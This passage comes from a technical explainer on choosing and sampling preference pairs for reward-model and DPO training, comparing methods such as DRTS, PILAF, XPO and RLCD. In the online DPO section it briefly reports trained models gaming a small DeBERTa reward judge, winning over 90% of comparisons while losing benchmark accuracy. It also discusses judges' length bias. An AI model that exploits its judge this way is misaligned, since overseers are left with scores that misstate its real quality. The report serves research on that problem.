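| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +33.9 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
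| DeltaQwen | +13.7 | +10.0 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

For DPO, all four rules that produced a large gap did far better than random pairs, while InfoMax and double Thompson sampling did worse. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, but its winners and losers differed by only 0.27 points on average. InfoMax often chose small, older models, whose responses varied unpredictably in quality, as in the choice of C and D. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random pairs.

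These averages depend heavily on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers. Without it, the mean gain falls to 8.3 points for DRTS and 6.7 for DeltaUCB, compared with 3.6 for random pairs. Much of the remaining gain comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. On the other two benchmarks, which test school mathematics and following explicit instructions, DeltaUCB gained 3.3 points on average and random pairs gained 2.6.

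Large quality gaps worked less well for training reward models. DeltaQwen, the best rule for DPO, was by far the worst for this task. Its winners always come from one model and its losers from another, so a reward model can predict the labels by learning to recognise the two models' styles. Random pairs did well, and Melikidze and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than the quality gap for reward models.

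The advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB over random pairs is uncertain for reward models. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gains on RewardBench 2 were 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 for random pairs. The settings may have differed from those in the main comparison, where DeltaUCB scored 33.9. The researchers had also tuned the prediction networks, which random choice doesn't use, separately for each rule and task. For DPO, the advantage remained over the five seeds, with average gains of 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB.

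### Double Thompson sampling in earlier work

Dwaracherla and colleagues had reported much better results for double Thompson sampling in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). They used it to choose pairs for training a reward model, measured uncertainty with a similar network, and found that the method needed far fewer labels to reach a given level of performance.

The two findings may be compatible. Comparing strong responses with each other is useful if the reward model will later rank strong responses. It is less useful if the model must also identify poor ones, because the training data contain so few. In ActiveUltraFeedback, for example, the rejected responses in pairs selected by double Thompson sampling scored 4.58 out of 5 on average. DPO depends even more directly on the contrast within each pair, and these pairs had little.

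### A test against random pairs in online DPO

ActiveUltraFeedback draws on 30 models, but many teams sample only from the model they are training. Muldrew and colleagues designed a selection rule for this setting in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) and reported that it sped up learning and improved the final result. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the rule against random pairs.

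Each round starts with a batch of prompts, to which the current policy writes several responses $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(m)}$. The rule keeps the prompts with the highest estimated entropy,

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log \pi\big(y^{(j)} \mid x\big),$$

which is high when the policy's own responses are improbable. Among those prompts, it selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. A judge labels the pairs, the policy trains on them, and the next round begins.

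Although Oh and colleagues call the rule uncertainty-based, its second step picks pairs in which the policy gives one response a high chance of winning. One argument for this is that the DPO update is largest when a label contradicts a confident prediction. If the policy gives one response a 95% chance of winning, a label that agrees has a weight of 0.05 in the update and one that disagrees has 0.95. But most labels will agree if the policy is well calibrated.

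The rule also has weaknesses that follow from its formulas. All implicit rewards are zero before the first update, so they give the second step no information. The entropy score favours prompts that get long answers, because a response's log-probability is summed over its tokens.

Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about helpfulness, harmlessness and following instructions. Several reward models and versions of GPT-5 served as judges. For each run, the researchers measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, and how the trained model's accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

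The selection rule had no consistent advantage. With Qwen3-1.7B and a strong reward model as judge, win rates were 50–60% under both methods, with no significant difference. With GPT-5-mini as judge, random pairs did better. Each round of selection and training also took about 20.2 times as long as a round with random pairs.

High win rates from a weak judge could be misleading. Some models learned to produce responses that a small DeBERTa reward model preferred in over 90% of comparisons, but lost more than ten points on the benchmarks.

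The rule did help prevent such collapses in Gemma-2B, the most fragile of the models. In the harmlessness experiments with the DeBERTa judge, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12.35 points with random pairs but only 0.39 with selected pairs. With another judge, it fell by 9.55 points with random pairs and rose by 0.06 with selected pairs. The standard deviations for random pairs were 14 to 16 points, larger than the average falls, because some runs collapsed and others didn't. The differences were much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, and greater stability never brought a meaningful gain in win rate.

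Oh and colleagues point out that larger models may behave differently and that they tested only one selection rule, so their results don't rule out a benefit from D-optimal selection or from a rule like DRTS, which uses a separately trained reward model to find quality gaps. An extra half hour of computation per round matters a lot when a judge model labels the pairs in seconds, but little when specialists take a week.

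In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) got better results from selecting pairs on mathematics problems. Their starting model solved 23.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Four rounds of training with randomly chosen pairs raised its accuracy to 34.6%. Selecting pairs by entropy raised it to 36.6%, by difference in implicit reward to 37.3%, and by both together to 39.4%. On a harder set of competition problems, however, none of these rules beat random choice after the first round. All four methods scored between 11.0% and 11.4%, up from 4.6%.

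### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most obviously in their pools. Melikidze and colleagues could compare a response from a model with hundreds of billions of parameters with one from a model a thousand times smaller. Random pairs differed by about one point on the judge's five-point scale, while the pairs DRTS selected differed by 2.8. Two samples from the same policy are likely to be closer in quality, which leaves a selection rule with smaller differences to choose from. Melikidze and colleagues also report that smaller pools can stay competitive if their models are diverse, which suggests that variety matters more than the number of responses.

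This can't be the whole explanation, because selection has sometimes worked with a single policy. Lin and colleagues generally got higher rewards with ActiveDPO than with random pairs, and Han and colleagues' plug-in design beat its baseline on film reviews. Both methods choose pairs by the direction of the gradient as well as the size of the predicted gap, so they are less likely to choose many pairs that would change the policy in the same way.

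The choice of pairs also depends on whether the team is training a reward model or a DPO policy. A reward model has to score many kinds of response, including some that neither the best nor the worst model in the pool would write, and random pairs cover that range fairly well. A DPO policy only has to learn which direction to change in, and a modest number of clear examples may be enough for that. DeltaQwen is the clearest example of the difference, since the same pairs produced the best policy and the worst reward model.

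The ranking of pair-selection methods depends on the loss function, even among losses that train the policy directly. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their comparison with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. With enough data, random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better than they had with DPO, while DeltaQwen did much worse. DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed near the top and needed fewer pairs to get there. Random pairs therefore did poorly in the main table partly because the models were trained with DPO.

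Label noise may be another reason to select clear differences. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for close calls being unpredictable, but it treats the errors as random. A judge with a slight preference for longer answers will decide many close calls by length, always in the same direction, and more labels would then teach the policy to write longer answers. The same bias would rarely reverse the verdict when one answer is much better, so selecting clear differences reduces the influence of the judge's minor biases on the training data.

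That matters less for mathematics problems, where answers can be checked. Xu and colleagues also measured success by accuracy, so their models couldn't score well merely by producing responses a judge favored. In the harmlessness experiments, though, win rate could rise because the model was better or because it exploited a weakness in the judge. With a measure that unreliable, a modest benefit from selecting pairs would be hard to detect.

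There is little evidence that picking pairs by predicted reward alone beats picking them at random when a team samples only from its own policy. The evidence for choosing pairs with large quality gaps is much stronger when the pool is varied and training uses DPO, though it comes from a model's judgements rather than people's. Neither approach reliably finds the rare short, complete answers that would show how people weigh brevity against completeness. If people value completeness as much as they dislike length, as in the earlier example, choosing large gaps would favour such answers, but only if the pool contained one and the reward model already scored it highly.

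## Changing how the responses are sampled

A selection rule can only choose from responses the team has already generated. If the pool has no short, complete answer, the team can draw more responses from the same distribution or change the distribution. Changing the distribution can make some combinations of length and completeness more common and others rarer, but it doesn't let the team set either attribute for any one response.

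### Sampling from the current policy

The simplest change is to sample from the policy being trained instead of the reference policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines offline learning as using a fixed log of reference-policy responses, and online learning as updating the sampling policy each round. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) update the sampling policy at every training step. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a larger language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that label immediately.

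Sampling responses from the current policy throughout training removes a mismatch between the responses the policy learns from and those it generates. Guo and colleagues distinguish two causes. A fixed dataset may come from a different model, so its responses differ from the policy's from the start. Even if they match at first, the policy's responses change as it trains.

As the policy improves, its samples can provide comparisons that were rare under the reference policy. In the two-attribute example at $r = 0.9$, suppose again that people value completeness as much as they dislike length. Only about 5% of random pairs from the reference policy compare a short complete answer with one of the two common types. After training at $\beta = 0.5$, short complete answers make up 59% of the output, and 48% of random pairs make this kind of comparison. The correlation between length and completeness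 falls from 0.9 to about 0.26.

It also stops supplying others. Long incomplete answers fall from one in 40 to about one in 5,000. At $\beta = 0.1$ nearly every answer is short and complete, so nearly every pair matches on both attributes, and labels on matching pairs give no information about either weight. This is harmless if the policy is right, but if a biased judge or a few unlucky labels have led it to produce the wrong kind of answer, its samples will rarely include the answers that could correct it.

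Guo and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and used a large version as the labeller. People compared answers from a model trained with online DPO and one trained with offline DPO, which uses an existing dataset. On summarisation, they preferred the online model's answer 64% of the time and the offline model's 8% of the time, with ties making up the rest. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpfulness, and 60% and 4% for harmlessness.

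The two models differed in their labels as well as their samplers. People had labelled the offline pairs, while a language model labelled the online ones. The online model also used far more labels. It trained on 128 new pairs per step and overtook the offline model after about 4,000 steps, or 512,000 labels. The experiment is good evidence for online collection when labels are cheap, but it doesn't show that an on-policy label is more useful than an offline one.

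In a further test, Guo and colleagues prompted the judge to favor shorter answers. The policy's average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40, and its answers were still better than the starting model's. A team can therefore change later samples by changing the judge's instructions. But the labels then partly reflect those instructions, so the team can't use them to measure how much the judge would otherwise favor short answers.

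### How PILAF draws a pair

In *PILAF* (2025), Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues change the sampler itself. They start with the implicit reward of the current policy, $r_\theta = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and use it to define two tilted versions of that policy:

$$\pi^+_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)}, \qquad \pi^-_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-r_\theta(x,y)}.$$

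If one response has an implicit reward 2 higher than another, $\pi^+_\theta$ multiplies the odds of drawing it rather than the other by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and $\pi^-_\theta$ divides them by the same factor. For each prompt, PILAF has a 50% chance of drawing both responses from the current policy, as usual. Otherwise, it draws one from $\pi^+_\theta$ and the other from $\pi^-_\theta$. A labeller compares the two responses, and the policy is trained on the label with DPO.

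Drawing a whole response from a tilted policy is hard, because the normalising constant is a sum over all possible responses. Feng and colleagues approximate it one token at a time. Let $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ be the logits of the current and reference policies, the scores that each model converts into probabilities for the next token. PILAF samples the next token using

$$(1+\beta)\,h_\theta - \beta\, h_{\text{ref}} \;\text{ for } \pi^+_\theta, \qquad (1-\beta)\,h_\theta + \beta\, h_{\text{ref}} \;\text{ for } \pi^-_\theta.$$

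Suppose the current policy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the reference gives it 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first tilt multiplies the token's relative weight by $2^{0.1}$, or about 1.07. A run of 100 such tokens would multiply the response's weight by about 1,000. The approximation assumes that the link between policy and reward that DPO uses for complete responses also holds for partial ones.

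We can also express the tilts as changes in the KL penalty. If the current policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ for some reward $r$, then

$$\pi^{\pm}_\theta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(1/\beta \,\pm\, 1)\,r}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier on the reward is 10 for the current policy and 11 and 9 for the two tilted policies. So PILAF compares a response from a policy with a slightly weaker KL penalty with one from a policy with a slightly stronger penalty. The relative difference is larger at $\beta = 0.5$, where the current policy's multiplier is 2 and the tilted policies' multipliers are 3 and 1. In the two-attribute example, 78% of the trained policy's tilted pairs would compare a short complete answer with a common type, against 48% of its ordinary pairs.

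### Why the tilt helps

DPO and the KL-penalised objective respond differently to the same error. For a given pair, let $u$ be the implicit reward gap and $u^*$ the true gap. The average DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(u^*) - \sigma(u)$, while the gradient of the objective depends on $u^* - u$. For small errors,

$$\sigma(u^*) - \sigma(u) \approx p(1-p)\,(u^* - u), \qquad p = \sigma(u).$$

With ordinary on-policy sampling, DPO therefore gives less weight to pairs in which the policy predicts a clear winner. When the policy gives one response a 99% chance of winning, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 1/25 of its value for a tie, even if the policy's error in the reward gap is the same.

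PILAF compensates by drawing such pairs more often. In the exact version of the method, the probability of drawing $y$ and $y'$ is proportional to

$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_\theta(y')\Big[1 + \tfrac12\big(e^{u} + e^{-u}\big)\Big] = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_\theta(y')}{2\,p(1-p)}.$$

The 1 in the brackets comes from the ordinary pairs, and the other term comes from the tilted pairs. Multiplying by $p(1-p)$ cancels the denominator. Feng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable weight on each prompt, the DPO gradient points in the direction that increases the objective fastest, up to a second-order error. The exact version also adjusts the coin for each prompt, but the practical version drops both that adjustment and the weights.

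The same cancellation occurs in the information matrix, which determines the precision of the estimates and also contains $p(1-p)$. Feng and colleagues show that under PILAF's sampling, this matrix reduces to the covariance of the reward gradients over the best policy's own responses. Apart from a constant, this is the matrix $I_\pi$ from the trace criterion, so the estimates are most precise where errors would reduce the objective most. With $K$ parameters and $n$ labels, the shortfall in the objective is at most roughly proportional to $K/n$, whatever the true reward.

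Random on-policy pairs come close to this when rewards differ little, because $p(1-p)$ is then near 0.25 for every pair and there is little variation to cancel. We saw this in the two-attribute example, where the trace criterion for random pairs didn't depend on the correlation. PILAF's theoretical advantage should be largest when the policy's responses vary a lot in reward. But PILAF doesn't maximise the information in each label. Feng and colleagues note that a label is most informative when the two responses have similar rewards and very different gradients, and PILAF draws fewer pairs with similar rewards than ordinary sampling does.

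### PILAF against other samplers

Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They compared it with three other samplers, each of which got one label per pair:

- ordinary sampling, with both responses from the current policy
- best-of-8, which generates eight responses and pairs those with the highest and lowest implicit reward
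- a hybrid, which pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference and adds an exploration term to the loss

In the iterative setting, the researchers collected labels on a large batch of new pairs before training the policy on them. In the online setting, they collected new pairs at every step. The objective in the table is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence.

| Sampler | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Iterative: objective | Online: reward | Online: KL | Online: objective |
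|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

(For the hybrid in the online setting, the paper gives an objective of −8.96, which doesn't match its own reward and KL figures. The table uses the value that those figures imply. The hybrid comes last either way.)

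PILAF had the highest reward and the best objective in both settings. The hybrid stayed closer to the reference model in the iterative setting, as did best-of-8 in the online setting, but both earned lower rewards. PILAF's advantage over ordinary sampling came mostly from staying closer to the reference model. In the iterative setting, it led by 1.38 on the objective, with 1.02 from lower KL divergence and 0.36 from higher reward. In the online setting, the two samplers ended with almost the same reward.

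In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other samplers' final results with about 40% less training, and so with about 40% fewer labels. An average pair takes 1.5 times as much compute to generate as an ordinary one, because a tilted response requires running both the current and the reference model. Even with 40% fewer pairs, generation would therefore take about 90% as much compute as ordinary sampling. The saving is almost entirely in labels, which is where it matters most when people do the labelling.

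An 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork, labelled these pairs instead of people. Its labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, as the theory assumes, and it also scored the results. All the runs started from a policy that had already had a round of ordinary training. PILAF needs this because both tilted policies are identical to the current one while the implicit rewards are zero.

### Faster convergence in steps, not labels

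Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, arrived at a similar mixture by asking how quickly DPO converges. Their theory gives each response its own adjustable score and assumes exact gradients, as if every step had unlimited labels. They track the largest gap between a true reward difference and the implicit one. After $T$ steps, this error is at most

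$$0.588^{\,T} \;\text{ for uniform sampling}, \qquad 0.611^{\,2^T - 1} \;\text{ for their mixed sampler}.$$

The first bound gives linear convergence, in which each step removes at least a fixed share of the error. The second gives quadratic convergence, in which the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. After five steps the bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002, and uniform sampling would need 29 steps to bring its bound down to 0.0000002. Shi and colleagues also give an example with three responses in which uniform sampling converges no faster than linearly, so the gap isn't just the result of a loose bound.

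The mixed sampler is fast because it cancels the factor $p(1-p)$, as PILAF does. A suitable step size then removes the linear part of the error, leaving only a squared term.

A step with an exact gradient uses unlimited labels, so this result is little help in estimating how many labels a team needs. Shi and colleagues also analyse noisy gradients, and in that case the mixed sampler quickly reduces the error to about 14 times the noise level. Reducing the error further requires less noise in the gradients, and therefore more labels per step.

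For language models, they mix logits as PILAF does, but with fixed weights. One response uses 3/2 of the current policy's logits minus 1/2 of the reference's, and the other uses half of each. They tested this sampler on Safe-RLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts, with a reward model as both labeller and judge. After three rounds, the trained models beat the reference model on the following shares of test prompts:

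| Sampler | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|
| Both responses from the reference policy | 73.3% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% |
| One from each | 78.7% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% |

The mixed sampler's headline gain of 7.4 points is measured against sampling from the reference policy. Switching to sampling from the current policy gives 5 of those points, and the mixed sampler adds the other 2.4. On a second set of prompts, the mixed sampler gained 5.4 points over sampling from the reference policy but only 0.9 over sampling from the current policy, which is less than the variation between training runs.

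### Adding an exploration term

PILAF and the mixed sampler amplify preferences that the policy has already begun to learn, so they don't help when the labels so far don't indicate which rare responses are good. In the two-attribute example, suppose mixed responses are so rare that none appears in the first rounds. People who value completeness as much as they dislike length are indifferent between the two common types, so the labels split evenly. The implicit reward stays flat, the tilted policies are the same as the current one, and the policy keeps writing the same two types of response.

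Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that ordinary online DPO can get stuck like this. In their example, which has only two possible responses, every policy that online DPO produces for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds may fall at least 1/8 short of the best objective value. That is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$ but only six at $\beta = 0.05$, so the result matters mainly when the KL penalty is weak and the best policy can be very different from the reference.

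Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round it draws a response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference, and gets a label for the pair. It then chooses the policy that minimises

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \text{DPO loss on all labels so far}.$$

Minimising the first term lowers the probability that the policy gives to the reference responses, which moves probability towards other responses. The DPO loss limits this shift by penalising policies that contradict the labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

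In the example, the labels show only that the weights on length and completeness sum to zero. Weights of 0 and 0, −1 and +1, and +1 and −1 all fit them. With zero weights, the policy keeps writing the common types, so their probability stays high. XPO favors the other two choices because each moves the policy away from the common types and towards a mixed type. If XPO picks −1 and +1, the policy writes short complete answers, which beat the reference's common answers 88% of the time, and the labels confirm those weights. If it picks +1 and −1, the policy writes long incomplete answers, which lose 88% of the time, and the next update discards those weights.

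Reinforcement learning researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner acts on the most favourable estimate consistent with its data, and either earns a high reward or learns that the estimate was wrong. As described earlier, Song and colleagues treat DPO's drift towards unseen responses as a failure. XPO encourages that drift but then collects labels on the new responses.

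Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, XPO's shortfall is at most roughly proportional to

$$e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

where $R$ is the range of rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, and $C$ is a measure they call coverability. To compute $C$, we look for the single sampling distribution that best covers the responses of every policy under consideration, and take the largest ratio by which any policy's probability for a response exceeds that distribution's. With two possible responses, an even split keeps $C$ at 2 or below, even if the reference policy almost never produces one of them. The bound therefore doesn't depend on how well the reference policy covers good responses. It does assume that the best policy is among those under consideration. The factor $e^{2R}$ also grows quickly. It is about 3,000 if rewards span 4 points, because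 labels on lopsided pairs say little about the size of the gap.

Experimental support is limited. Xie and colleagues report that in a preliminary test XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data. But Feng and colleagues used a hybrid that combines XPO's sampling with its modified loss as a baseline, and it ended with the lowest reward in both of their settings. In the iterative setting, it still came second on the combined objective because it stayed close to the reference.

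*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) describes a similar method, SELM. Its term favours responses that might have high rewards, which the paper contrasts with sampling unseen responses indiscriminately. In the two-attribute example, such a term would not favour long incomplete answers once the labels had shown them to be bad, even if they were rare. The paper calls SELM provably sample-efficient, but Xie and colleagues, writing at about the same time, say the version they saw had no such guarantee.

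### Choosing policies instead of responses

A team could apply optimal design to the choice of policies to sample from. Let $\phi(\pi)$ be the average feature vector of the responses that policy $\pi$ produces. The difference $\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')$ then takes the place of $z$. For example, one policy might produce short answers and another long ones, without the team setting the length of either answer.

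Zhan and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for agents that act in an environment. Their method is reward-agnostic, meaning that it plans which behaviour to collect without knowing the reward. As Schlaginhaufen and colleagues summarise the result, it finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best using at most about

$$\frac{|S|^2 |A| K + \kappa^2 K^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $K$ is the number of features, and $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. In text every partial response is a state, so $|S|$ is astronomically large. The method also has to find policies that maximise a measure of uncertainty, which is intractable even in small environments. Ordinary reinforcement learning is easier because it maximises an average reward.

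Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid the hard maximisation by using random rewards. Their algorithm draws a vector of reward weights from a normal distribution centred on the current estimate, with more spread in directions where past comparisons were uninformative. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on that reward, without a separate exploration bonus. If the labels so far can't separate the effect of length from that of completeness, some draws will favour short responses and others long ones, so the resulting policies will produce both.

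A second version of the algorithm uses fewer labels. It collects unlabelled pairs from these policies until the determinant of their information matrix, computed without the $p(1-p)$ weights, has grown by a set factor. It then selects pairs greedily by D-optimality, as with a fixed pool, and may label an informative pair more than once. It stops when the determinant for the selected pairs matches the one that labelling every collected pair once would give. The labellers can work in parallel because no labels are needed until the batch is complete.

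The theory for the first version bounds the number of rounds at about $\kappa K^3/\varepsilon^2$, which does not depend on the number of states. It avoids that dependence by assuming that the reinforcement learning step can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward, so the bound does not include the work that step must do to explore the environment.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, using the task's built-in reward to supply the labels. Over ten runs, the algorithm performed about as well as reinforcement learning given the true reward, both with and without optimal design. The version with optimal design performed best and needed far fewer labels. Doing the same with a language model would take a lot of compute, because the method trains a new policy for every random reward. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge this problem,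 and they tested the method only on simple control tasks.

### What the base model still limits

Better exploration can reduce the number of labels without reducing the number of responses a team must generate. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the two separately. They measure how well the base model, which serves as the reference policy, covers the best policy's responses by

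$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This is roughly the number of draws from the base model needed to find a good response by chance. They prove that, up to constants, any algorithm may have to generate at least

$$\min\big\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R/\beta}\big\}$$

responses. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from every policy under consideration as well as from the base model. The number of labels has no such lower limit, and XPO's guarantee shows that it can stay moderate when coverage is poor.

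In the earlier case, one response in two million is short and complete, and $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy writes such answers 99.6% of the time, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about two million. XPO needed only a few labels to find them in the two-attribute example, because there were only two directions to try and we assumed it could sample from any policy it chose. But a language model writes one token at a time, and Foster and colleagues point out that a tilted policy may have no simple token-by-token form, even when the base model does. Sampling from it exactly, by drawing from the base model and rejecting most of the results, would take about two million draws per answer. Training the model or mixing its logits takes much less computation, but only approximates the tilted policy.

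Foster and colleagues also propose an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that nearly matches the lower bound. It uses extra computation to draw responses from the base model, narrows the search with them, and requests labels for only a few. The number of labels and the running time are both polynomially bounded, and the running time depends on $C_{\text{cov}}$. They prove that methods like XPO, which explore only by changing the training loss, can't guarantee polynomial bounds on both, even with good coverage. XPO's bound on labels therefore doesn't ensure that its policy can be computed in a reasonable time. These results apply to policies that are linear in fixed features, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model.

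Exploring within a response can reduce the amount of sampling needed. If a good answer requires ten unusual choices, each with a probability of one in ten, the base model writes the whole answer about once in ten billion draws. A learner that can return to a promising partial answer and try different continuations has a one in ten chance at each choice. Foster and colleagues prove a bound based on this token-level coverage, but they also assume that the value of a partial answer is linear in known features. A labeller who compares only finished answers doesn't directly provide that value.

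These samplers only reweight the base model's probabilities, so none of them adds a direction that the model lacks entirely. As we saw, the model rarely has such gaps, but many samplers create them by cutting off unlikely tokens. Tilting the logits may push a token below the cut-off or lift one above it, and lifting one lets the sampler produce a combination that it couldn't before.

To be labeled, a rare combination must become common enough to appear in the sampled responses. If short complete answers again make up one in two million of the base model's responses, but $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy produces one about every 37,000 responses. If the policy has learned the right reward, PILAF's upward tilt raises this to about one in 5,000. That is 400 times the base model's rate, but a pool of 64 responses from the tilted policy would still contain such an answer only about 1.3% of the time.

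## Writing or editing responses to vary one attribute

A team that can't get a short, complete answer by sampling can still make one, for example by shortening a long, complete one. In the earlier case where one response in a million was mixed, finding 200 mixed responses by sampling took about 200 million draws, whereas an editor could produce them with 200 edits. The team could then write all four types of answer for each of 100 prompts and run the full designed study of 200 comparisons.

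How closely the result resembles a conjoint grid depends on how the team makes the responses. Raising the sampling temperature gives the least control, because it doesn't determine how two responses differ. An instruction such as "answer in one sentence" targets an attribute, but the model may drop half the content to fit. Rewriting gives more control, since a person or a model starts from a finished response and tries to change only one attribute. Writing every response by hand gives the most control, because the writers can revise each one until it fits the design. This is slow, and if people write only some of the responses, their style becomes another difference within the pairs.

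### Opposite instructions

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) built each pair from two versions of a prompt, one encouraging a desired attribute and one discouraging it. For harmlessness, the versions might differ only in a bracketed note asking for a "harmless" or a "harmful" response. The model answered both versions, and the researchers labelled the answer to the encouraging version as preferred without asking anyone to compare the two.

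The method was meant to fix a problem with AI labels on ordinary samples. In one conversation, a user wanted to make an insulting claim about someone. Both ordinary samples helped the user, yet the AI judge gave one a 58% chance of being better. Given opposite instructions, the model wrote one answer that warned against the idea and another that encouraged it.

Yang and colleagues tried to word the two prompts as similarly as possible, since any unintended difference could affect the responses. They suggest that similar wording often matters more than strongly opposed instructions.

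Human raters compared answers from two trained models at a time, and the two models' scores sum to nine. When LLaMA-7B generated the training data, the RLCD model averaged 5.62 for harmlessness, against 3.38 for a model trained on ordinary pairs with AI labels. When the larger LLaMA-30B generated the data, the scores were 4.71 and 4.29, and the two methods were nearly tied on helpfulness. The larger model probably labeled ordinary pairs more accurately, which would reduce RLCD's advantage.

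Giving a model opposite instructions controls which of two answers has more of an attribute, but not how much more. Because the answers are sampled separately, they may also differ in other ways. For example, a harmful answer may be shorter or blunter than the harmless one. Producing one answer by rewriting the other reduces these extra differences.

### Why rewriting once gives a biased estimate

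*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses rewriting to measure how much an attribute affects a reward model's score. When a language model rewrites a response to add or remove the attribute, it also makes other changes, so simply comparing the scores before and after doesn't isolate the attribute's effect.

Reber and colleagues tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its reward, which it shouldn't. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

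Their solution is to rewrite the first rewrite to restore the attribute, then compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of this review started with a vowel again, had no typos and, like the first, scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero.

To see when this works, let $a$ be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let $s$ stand for everything the editor might change by accident. Suppose that the reward is $f(a) + h(s)$, leaving out features that editing never affects. A response starts with $a = 1$ and side features $s$. The first rewrite has $a = 0$ and side features $s'$, and the second has $a = 1$ and side features $s''$. The two estimates are

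$$\text{one rewrite:}\quad [f(1) - f(0)] + [h(s) - h(s')],$$

$$\text{two rewrites:}\quad [f(1) - f(0)] + [h(s'') - h(s')].$$

The last bracket in the second line averages zero if the editor's accidental changes don't depend on whether it adds or removes the attribute. The formula also assumes those changes affect the reward by the same amount with or without the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove their estimates are unbiased under these two assumptions.

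As typos were added to more words, the estimate from one rewrite became more negative, while the estimate from two stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

They also applied it to several leading reward models. Length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested, so some of the "length bias" people attribute to reward models may come from other ways long responses differ.

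Completeness is harder to isolate because making an answer complete usually adds words, and making it incomplete again removes them. The change in length depends on the direction of the rewrite, so it doesn't cancel. Suppose a reward model has the weights from our earlier example, +1 for completeness and −1 for length, and every edit that completes an answer also turns it from short to long. The reward rises by 2 for completeness and falls by 2 for length, so even two rewrites would show no effect of completeness.

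That may be the right answer for a developer deciding whether to ask the model for fuller responses, since users would get the extra words too, but it is wrong for a team that wants separate weights for length and completeness.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. We'll call an answer complete if it covers five steps: blotting, rinsing, treating with detergent, washing, and checking the stain before tumble-drying. A team could write these four answers:

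| | Short (14 words) | Long (64 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Blot, rinse cold, work in detergent, wash. Don't tumble-dry until the stain is gone. | Blot the stain with a clean cloth as soon as you can, without rubbing, because rubbing pushes the wine further into the fibres. Then rinse it from the back with cold water. Work in a little liquid detergent, leave it for ten minutes and wash the shirt as usual. Before you tumble-dry it, check that the stain has gone, since heat can set it. |
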